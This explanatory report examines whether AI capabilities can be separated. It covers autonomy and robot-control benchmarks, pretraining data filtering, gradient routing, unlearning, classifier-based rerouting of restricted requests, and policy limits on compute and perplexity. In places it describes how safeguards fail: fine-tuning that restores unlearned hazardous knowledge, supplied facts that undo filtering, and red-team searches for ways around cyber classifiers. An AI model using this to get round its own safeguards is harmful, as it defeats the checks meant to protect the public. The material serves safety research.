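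Computer use has since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of one of these tests, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. We can't convert these scores into time horizons without knowing how long the tasks take humans, but they show that models no longer fail most tasks of this kind.

Autonomy and knowledge now rise together across models. In the leaderboard data that Zhu analysed, tests of paid work and tool use correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with one another. High scores still don't guarantee competence in a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that ranked highest on its general index.

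METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for instance, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

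### What training in acting adds

The history of language models suggests that knowledge alone did not make them agents. GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already translate and answer trivia questions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how developers took two years to turn such a model into a chatbot, then spent further years on extended reasoning, tool use and ways of managing a long working record. Capable agents such as Claude Code arrived in 2025. But base models also became much better during those years, so this history can't show how much autonomy the added techniques produced.

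If any autonomy is trained separately from knowledge and reasoning, it most likely comes from reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. According to the post, growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. If that is right, much of the recent gain came from a stage of training that a developer could reduce or redirect.

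Evidence from 2025 suggests a smaller effect. ryan_greenblatt (2025) notes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning without producing a very large jump. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was faster than before, but much slower than it might have been if lack of practice at acting were the only thing holding models back.

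The weak results on judgement tasks fit the view that practice matters, since developers can't easily reward such work. If autonomy came entirely from general reasoning, it would probably differ less between programming and judgement tasks. But models may reason less well about questions with no clear answer, in which case they would do badly even if they didn't have to act.

A model's autonomy also depends partly on how people run it. In its hacking tests, AISI deliberately limited how much text models could generate and gave them only simple supporting software. It says both choices led it to underestimate what the models can do. In its network simulations, performance was likely to keep improving even beyond a text budget 40 times as large.

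### Robot control as a test of spread

Robot control is a useful test of whether general skill spreads to new kinds of action, because the internet contains far less material on moving a hand than on writing a program. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) kept each language model fixed and changed how it controlled a robot. Depending on the test, the model commanded the joints directly, wrote a control program, trained a controller by reinforcement learning, or gave instructions to a pretrained policy, a separate network that turns commands into coordinated movements.

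The method of control mattered as much as the choice of model. When models moved a robotic arm directly, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, adding a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the camera image raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Access to a pretrained policy helped every model even more. Longer reasoning made little difference in most tests.

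These results show how much ability a model can gain from outside tools without any change to its weights, but also the limits of such help. On the familiar kitchen tasks, the pretrained policy did better by itself than under the supervision of any language model, because the models sometimes overruled its good decisions. But on three new tasks that the policy could never complete, several models improved on it, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

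Berman and colleagues also invented a game, similar to pinball, that no model could have seen in training. First attempts were about equally good on average across most generations of Claude, but newer models improved much more on later attempts when they could write and revise a control program. This looks like a general ability to learn from failure, which any agent needs. The ability may have come from better reasoning or from practice at correcting programs.

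General models made rapid progress in the following months. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

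Success varied greatly between tasks. Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Knowing what to do with laundry is easy for a language model, so the difficulty must lie mainly in doing it.

Language models that are better at programming have mostly been better at controlling robots too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two skills across 21 models, which makes sense because these models control robots by writing code. The newest leading models are exceptions. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher on the robotics index than expected from its programming scores, and a 400-point lead on that index means ten times the odds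 of outscoring a rival. Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at programming than its predecessor but gained only 70 points at robotics.

Playground suggests that companies have begun fine-tuning their models for robots, although its data can't confirm this. If they have, robot control improved first along with programming and then much faster through direct training.

### General models and purpose-built robot models

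Most purpose-built robot models are less separate from language models than AlphaFold is. Google made RT-2, an early example, by training an existing language model further on 130,000 demonstrations of robot movement. Others depend more on specialised data. Generalist, a robotics company, collected over half a million hours of recordings from people wearing pincers fitted with sensors. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the resulting model was 99% reliable on manual tasks. No general model comes close to 99% on the humanoid's household chores, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

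When general and dedicated models take the same tests, which type does better depends on the task. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat dedicated ones at following instructions and understanding spatial relationships. All four trailed Paimon, a dedicated model, at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Two general models now hold the top two places in Playground's overall ranking.

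General models are also slow and expensive. The best one completes about one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, and each success takes around 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, quotes one researcher who thinks a single large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement, and another who thinks such models are too slow to react and too large to run on a robot. A factory that needs one movement repeated reliably still has good reason to use a narrow model.

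### A separate layer or a by-product

If autonomy is trained separately, on top of knowledge and reasoning, a developer could give a model a scientist's knowledge without training it on long tasks. The years it took to get from GPT-3 to useful agents support the idea that autonomy is trained separately, as do the lag in computer use and the weakness of models at work that is hard to reward. The close correlation between scores on academic and agentic tests is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because companies train for both.

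On the other reading, autonomy follows from reasoning that stays reliable over many steps, and outside software supplies the rest. The robotics results support this, since the same model succeeded several times as often when given a simple cursor. If this reading is right, a company can't keep a model passive just by selling it as a question-answering tool, because a customer could add the software that turns it into an agent.

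A direct test would train two copies of one strong base model, one only on mathematics and science questions and the other also on long tasks with tools. Researchers would then give both the same supporting software and ample compute. If the first copy matched the second on exams but could handle only tasks of a few minutes, autonomy would be largely separate from knowledge and reasoning. If it could handle tasks nearly as long as the second copy could, autonomy would be mostly a by-product of them. The researchers should also try fine-tuning the first copy on a few hundred long tasks. If that were enough to add autonomy, leaving out the long-task training would offer little protection once the weights were public.

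Until someone runs such a test, it seems most likely that autonomy depends on both practice at acting and reasoning ability. Leaving out the practice would probably make a model noticeably less autonomous, especially in unfamiliar settings such as robot control. But its autonomy would still tend to grow as its reasoning became more reliable, so the developer would have to measure it again with each new version, using the best tools an outsider could build.

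## Leaving out or removing a hazardous capability

A developer that wants a general model without one hazardous skill can intervene at four points. It can filter the data before training, steer what the model learns about the subject into one part of the network and later delete that part, use unlearning on the finished model, or leave the skill in and restrict who may use it.

### Filtering the training data

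*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text connected with weapons and then trained language models from scratch. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text instead, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous skills. All three studies compared the resulting models with models trained on unfiltered data.

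| Study | Parameters | Left out | Effect on that subject | Effect on other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents on dual-use biology, about 8% to 9% of the total | No better than chance on the harder of two tests | No apparent overall loss outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | Documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant drop, even in ordinary chemistry and biology |
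| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Individual words and phrases about medicine | About chance on two medical exams (largest model) | Slight drop in biology, none in more distant subjects |

O'Brien and colleagues used a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", to flag any document that contained at least two of them. One version of the filter deleted every flagged document. In another, a small neural network checked the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

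The tests of weapons knowledge came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, so a model could score that high without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. Filtering reduced scores to chance on this harder test, but on the ordinary multiple-choice questions it worked less well than the best methods applied after training.

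Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Filtering cut the model's lead over guessing from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, which they describe as a 33% reduction. But a model that scores 33.7% before filtering has little knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that knows the subject well. They also found that a filter's performance on test documents didn't predict how well it would work in practice. The classifier that was best at recognising artificial examples of harmful text slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions when they used it as a second check on real data.

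Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because a model can learn part of a forbidden subject from documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. Deleting every page that contains such a phrase would also remove a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to mark medical tokens. In one version, they let the model read these tokens but did not train it to predict them. In the other, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

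Replacing the tokens had a larger effect than document filtering. With tokens replaced, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These ratios exaggerate the difference in knowledge, since each further reduction in error takes much more computing power than the last. But the filtered model also did badly when it had to write its own answers, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

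Filtering became more effective as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and suggests a reason for it. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from facts about the subject, which filtering removes from the training data.

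The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. In their experiments, even a small rise in the rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Deleting more borderline text can compensate for this, but it made their models somewhat worse at everything.

Filtering is simpler when the data isn't ordinary text. Genome databases, for example, record which virus a sequence comes from, whereas a text filter has to infer a passage's subject from its wording. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from the genomes of a wide range of organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They found that the model predicted the excluded viruses' sequences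 poorly and that its estimates of how mutations affect human viruses' proteins were close to chance.

### Steering hazardous learning into removable parts

Any hazardous example that a filter misses stays in the training data. Gradient routing, a method proposed in 2024, is meant to limit the harm from these misses. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. When a training example is labeled hazardous, the developer sets the gradient to zero everywhere else, so that only the reserved part changes. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

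Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and reserved about 2% to 3% of each layer for it. They switched the reserved part off while training on some of the non-biology articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

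This removed more biology knowledge than deleting all the biology articles did. It also removed more than a strict filter that deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well, and the model kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than it did under that filter. The model was slightly worse overall, as if it had been trained with about 5% to 6% less computing power.

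The method works despite missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled examples of that subject mostly change the reserved part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The share that leaked into the rest of the network was therefore

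965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With a filter, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

Roland and colleagues developed the idea into a method called GRAM, which adds a separate module for each hazardous subject. If *x* is the input to a layer, its output is

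core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible combinations of skills, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. Their main test used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

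Each model's score is how far through training an ordinary model reached the same error. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 matches it only as it was 60% of the way through. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general material, compared with 0.96 for filtering, so the modules reduced general performance only slightly. On the four real subjects, with half the labels missing, GRAM cut the score on removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering cut it only to 0.85.

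The cybersecurity result is limited evidence about hacking ability, because the module for that subject learned from research papers while ordinary programming code stayed in the core. A model without the module predicts security papers less well, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether it is worse at finding flaws in software. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a hazardous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, and they do not know whether later training would preserve the separation.

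*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, using models with 135 million and 8 billion parameters. When the training system detects an unwanted behaviour, it blocks changes to one set of added weights and doubles the changes to a second set, which the developer can switch off later. This could matter for skills that a model learns by practising rather than reading, but the developer must be able to recognise the unwanted behaviour when it appears.

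### Unlearning after training

Filtering and gradient routing require the developer to plan ahead. Unlearning is attractive because the developer can apply it to an existing model instead of retraining from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model.

The researchers who released WMDP also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which became a standard point of comparison. Let *h*(*x*) be the activity inside the network when it reads a text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) the activity before unlearning. RMU adjusts the weights to reduce

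‖*h*(hazardous text) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(other text) − *h*₀(other text)‖²

where *u* is a random direction and *c* sets its strength. The first term pushes the network's activity on hazardous text towards something meaningless. The second keeps its activity on other text close to what it was, and α sets how much this counts. The method disrupts how the model processes a subject, which doesn't necessarily erase what the weights contain.

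Further training can often restore knowledge that unlearning removed, but it is harder to add knowledge that a model never acquired. Shilov and colleagues needed about seven times as much data to undo their gradient-routing method as to undo RMU, an unlearning method. Rathi and Radford found a 13-fold difference between token removal and RMU in their largest models.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that unlearning affects the target most, other knowledge in the same field less, and distant subjects least, though they are still affected. This fits the pruning experiments on small networks, in which some neurons served more than one skill.

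It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that people can ask for the same knowledge in many different ways, so a fixed set of questions may miss some of what the model still knows. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that knowledge that seemed to be gone in single-question tests often came back in conversation. Stronger unlearning helped, but mainly by making the model's behaviour more rigid.

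The problem is larger for AI agents, which can keep notes, search the web and receive updates. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that testing the model alone is not enough to show that such a system has lost the knowledge. For now, unlearning is better seen as an extra obstacle to misuse than as a way to remove a skill from a model.

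### Restricting access to a skill the model still has

Anthropic takes the last approach with Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model. According to the system card for the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026), separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask Fable. If one detects a request about a restricted subject such as cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

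Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers intervene and about as well as Mythos 5 elsewhere. At launch in June 2026, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. But they covered most requests about biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A company can change what its classifiers block within weeks, whereas changing a data filter means training a new model.

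Safeguards can also differ between users. Anthropic gave cyber defenders a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, and planned to give selected biologists a version that kept those safeguards but removed the biology and chemistry ones. Each group can use different skills, but the model they share has all of them.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. The system card says that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

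Rerouting also becomes less restrictive as the weaker models improve. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged requests about cybersecurity now usually go to Opus 4.8 and those about biology to Opus 5. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's viral-shell and RNA tests, so rerouting may withhold little of those skills unless the safeguards on Opus 5 block the request.

### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

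Filtering works best on facts that appear in a limited number of recognisable documents. A model can't easily work out the symptoms of a rare disease or the genome of a virus if it has never read about them. Filtering is harder for a skill such as finding flaws in software, which develops largely from programming and general reasoning. Much of the text that teaches this skill looks harmless, and a filter strict enough to remove that text would also remove a good deal of ordinary programming material.

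The successful experiments removed medicine, biology, Spanish and viral genomes, all of which developers can identify by subject. Evidence on hacking suggests that it may be harder to leave out, since Claude Opus 5 became much better at building exploits than its predecessor without deliberate cyber training. Anthropic withheld practice tasks but may have left text about security in the data, so this result doesn't test filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit skills as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computer systems, and whether dangerous skills can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

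Rathi and Radford identify the same weakness in their own method. Their classifier marks words about medicine, but the words that most improve a skill may be about something else. O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing it, and the researchers suspect this is because insulting someone requires no precise information.

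O'Brien and colleagues also tested what happens when a user supplies the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and use them, so it offers much less protection when a model can search the web.

The questions in this test were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the summary, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a search tool adds little danger, because a person could use it without the model. That was reasonable for their models, which were weak even for their size, but it applies less to a model that can interpret the papers better than its user can. Circuit breaking, which is applied after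 training and scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, did stop the models from using the supplied facts, but it failed when the researchers combined supplied facts with further training.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use facts. A biologist would still have a knowledgeable assistant, but anyone who stole the weights would get a model without those facts. This would work much less well for hacking, because a capable programming model mainly needs the code it is asked to examine, which an attacker often already has.

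## Incentives, rules and proposals for advancing some capabilities and not others

Even when developers could train a narrow model, they often have commercial incentives to train a general one. A policy that favours selective progress has to change those incentives or override them with rules.

### Why companies train one model for everything

A general model lets a company spread the cost of pretraining over many markets. Suppose pretraining costs *F*, adapting the model to each market costs *a*, and building a separate narrow model for each market costs *s*. For *n* markets, the general model is cheaper when

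*F* + *n* × *a* < *n* × *s*

If *F* is $500 million, *a* is $5 million and *s* is $30 million, the general model is cheaper once there are more than 20 markets. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company that serves only weather forecasters would build a weather model, while a company that hopes to sell to every office would build a general one.

Transfer strengthens this incentive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large dataset. If so, money spent on the predictor improves every product built on it.

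Many customers also want help with mixed tasks. For one job, an office worker may need to read a contract, check the figures in a spreadsheet and write to a client in Spanish. With three specialised models, somebody has to move the work between them and deal with three suppliers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialisation, acknowledge that companies tend to integrate when contracts with suppliers are hard to specify, and that software gains value by connecting to other products the customer uses. They object that integration concentrates market power and lets one security breach harm more people. But customers and competitors bear much of that harm, so the company has little reason to stop integrating.

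BloombergGPT is the best-known attempt to resist these pressures. The financial data company Bloomberg announced this 50-billion-parameter language model in March 2023, with about half of its training text drawn from financial documents. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. In later comparisons on public financial tests, GPT-4 did better on most tasks, including questions that required arithmetic on company reports, though BloombergGPT was still better at picking out names. The comparison wasn't matched, since GPT-4 probably used on the order of 100 times as much computing power. But it shows that a much larger general model can overtake a specialist model in its own field, which is enough to discourage a company from building a specialist model.

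### Where small specialised models pay

A small model is cheaper to run than a large one. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the computation. In 2025, researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that much of an AI agent's work is repetitive enough for small models. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

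The saving justifies specialisation only if volume is high enough. If adapting a small model costs $200,000 and saves half a cent per request, a company recovers its money after 40 million requests. A bank that sorts millions of documents a week would soon reach that number, but a law firm with a few hundred unusual questions a day would need centuries.

Small models can also match the quality of large ones in a single field. The 35-billion-parameter materials model in *FrontierMat* performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on research problems in its subject. A factory also has reason to buy a purpose-built robot model, since controlling robots with general models is still slow and expensive.

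Most small language models are general models that developers have shrunk or fine-tuned. Their commercial success makes AI cheaper but doesn't make its development more selective, because somebody still has to train the general model first. The models that avoid this step, such as weather and protein predictors, succeeded where developers had plenty of data and could score the model's output by computer.

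### How the European Union defines a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, so regulators need a way to identify these models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared two weeks before those duties took effect in August 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the criteria in the guidelines are training that used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and an ability to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video.

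For language models, a common estimate of the computation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 1 billion parameters would pass 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters would pass it after 1.7 trillion. Training BloombergGPT took roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, and the model generates text, so a similar model today would meet both criteria despite its specialised purpose.

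Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, reports that the Commission raised the threshold from the 10²² in its working paper. The criterion is only indicative. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that a model above the threshold still falls outside the definition if it is specialised and lacks broad capabilities, and gives weather forecasting, gaming, transcription and image upscaling as examples. A transcription model needs this exception because it produces text, but weather and chess models produce numbers and moves, which don't meet the criterion anyway.

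For weather, the exception has made little practical difference so far. Even at full theoretical speed, GraphCast's 32 chips could have performed only about 2 × 10²² operations in four weeks, which is below the threshold. But the exception would let a company build a weather model 100 times larger without taking on the duties of a company that sells chatbots. Those duties include transparency and copyright rules, and the most advanced general models also face safety and security requirements. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

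This definition works even if capabilities are hard to separate, because it only sorts finished models into groups. But it relies on training computation, which is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. When lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation from larger models, and regulators often don't count the computation these methods use.

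El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the Act as a whole restricts some specialised models more than general ones, which they blame on lobbying by large AI companies. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye. The Act treats the models differently because its other rules depend on use, and the maker of a medical product has declared a risky use in advance. But if a company can avoid those rules by selling a general assistant that patients then consult about the same symptoms, the Act gives it an incentive to do so.

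### Restricting dangerous capabilities and paying for helpful ones

A work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies Bostrom's differential development to AI capabilities. Most plans for an international AI project would give it control of all training above some level of computation. The note argues that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. It proposes that the project control only training runs that are both very large and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

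AI research comes first on that list because, according to the note, it will probably cause most of the other problems. Once AI can fully automate AI research, progress could become so fast that governments have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive.

Forethought proposes two ways to enforce the restriction. Companies could need permission for any large training run, which they would get if they accepted oversight and agreed not to improve AI's ability to do AI research. Or the law could ban large models that improve that ability. Because only a handful of companies can afford such runs, the project could audit each model during training and place supervisors inside each company. The note compares the restriction to the law against fraud, which doesn't list every form fraud can take.

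Governments would also pay for "artificial wisdom", meaning capabilities, such as forecasting, that help society deal with the risks of AI. They could use grants, prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a future product if it meets a set standard.

The plan works only if AI research skill can be separated from other valuable skills, and this is its main difficulty. Much of AI research is programming, so a company that improves its coding agent will probably also improve its ability to build AI models. A rule based on what a training run is meant to improve would miss skills that emerge without being targeted, as the ability to build exploits did in Claude Opus 5. A rule based on what the trained model can do would cover those skills, but it might also apply to nearly every strong general model. According to the note, companies could still make large profits from AI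 that can't do AI research, but this is less convincing if they have to give up their best programming products.

A narrower restriction may be feasible. METR found that models are weaker at research judgement than at programming, so a regulator might allow systems that program well but forbid those that can also choose and run research projects. This would help only until general progress closed the gap.

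Subsidies have a related problem. If a government pays for accurate forecasts, the cheapest way to win the money may be to build a better general model. A prize for selective progress would have to set conditions on how the winning model was trained, or require tests showing that its hazardous skills had not also improved.

### Limiting the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre would restrict systems according to how many dangerous properties they combine. He accepts AI that is highly capable but narrow, or general but dependent on human oversight, or autonomous within a limited field. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at least until people know how to control them.

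His plan would make companies account for the computation they use and would set hard caps on computation for both training and operation, with some of the enforcement built into AI chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would qualify for safe harbours from this liability. Regulation would become stricter as systems became more capable and dangerous.

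Liability would weaken the commercial case for general models. In the earlier example, a general model costs the same as a set of narrow ones when there are 20 markets. If strict liability added an expected $100 million to the cost of the general model, the company would need more than 24 markets to justify it. Companies would then favour narrower products wherever generality had only a small advantage, and regulators wouldn't have to decide in advance which fields those are.

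Aguirre's plan requires less separability than Forethought's. A developer can stay within the limits by reducing any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and existing systems vary widely in how much of each they have. But generality and intelligence rise together in language models, so keeping these models within the limits depends mostly on keeping autonomy low. If reliable reasoning brings autonomy with it, or customers can add autonomy with outside software, a company could sell a model that complies when sold but exceeds the limits in use. Compute caps are a second safeguard, but they become less effective as methods improve. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

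Some draft treaties to halt work on superintelligence follow a simpler version of this approach. They cap the computation used in training, but would let an international body approve larger runs in fields it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These exemptions assume that a large training run can produce capabilities only in its intended field. That seems reasonable for a model trained only on road scenes or molecules, but much less so for a medical model built from a general language model, which brings its other skills with it.

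The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement lists no exemptions, but it doesn't cover narrow systems, however strong, because it defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories didn't have to agree on where a narrow system ends, but anyone who turned the statement into law would have to decide how many tasks count as "essentially all" and how to stop a company just short of that number.

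### Perplexity as a limit on general ability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit that doesn't distinguish between capabilities at all. Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity, together with other measurements, until they reach milestones in their ability to understand and monitor AI. For a text of *T* tokens, the usual measure is

log-perplexity = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token | earlier tokens)

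where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this power. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, but says he doesn't know which ones.

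He also published the scores of 13 OpenAI base models on text from the company's codebase that was not in their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the measure eight days later. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity also gives no obvious way to compare a model with people, since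 language models already guess the next token better than people do.

A limit on one number can control a hazardous skill only if the skill depends mainly on that number. Suppose a model's hacking ability is the sum of a part that follows from its general level and a part that comes from something else, such as practice:

hacking ability = *b* × general level + specific part

Capping a model's general capability level limits the part of its performance that comes from general ability, but not the part specific to a domain. If capabilities are tightly bundled, the specific part is small and the cap works, but it also holds back progress in medicine and mathematics. If they are separable, a company can stay below the cap and still build a dangerous specialized model. A rule based on a single measure of general capability therefore assumes that capabilities are bundled, while a policy of selective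 advancement assumes that they are separable.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December that perplexity is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (another name for log-perplexity), but they score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability, as 凤凰网科技 reports. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

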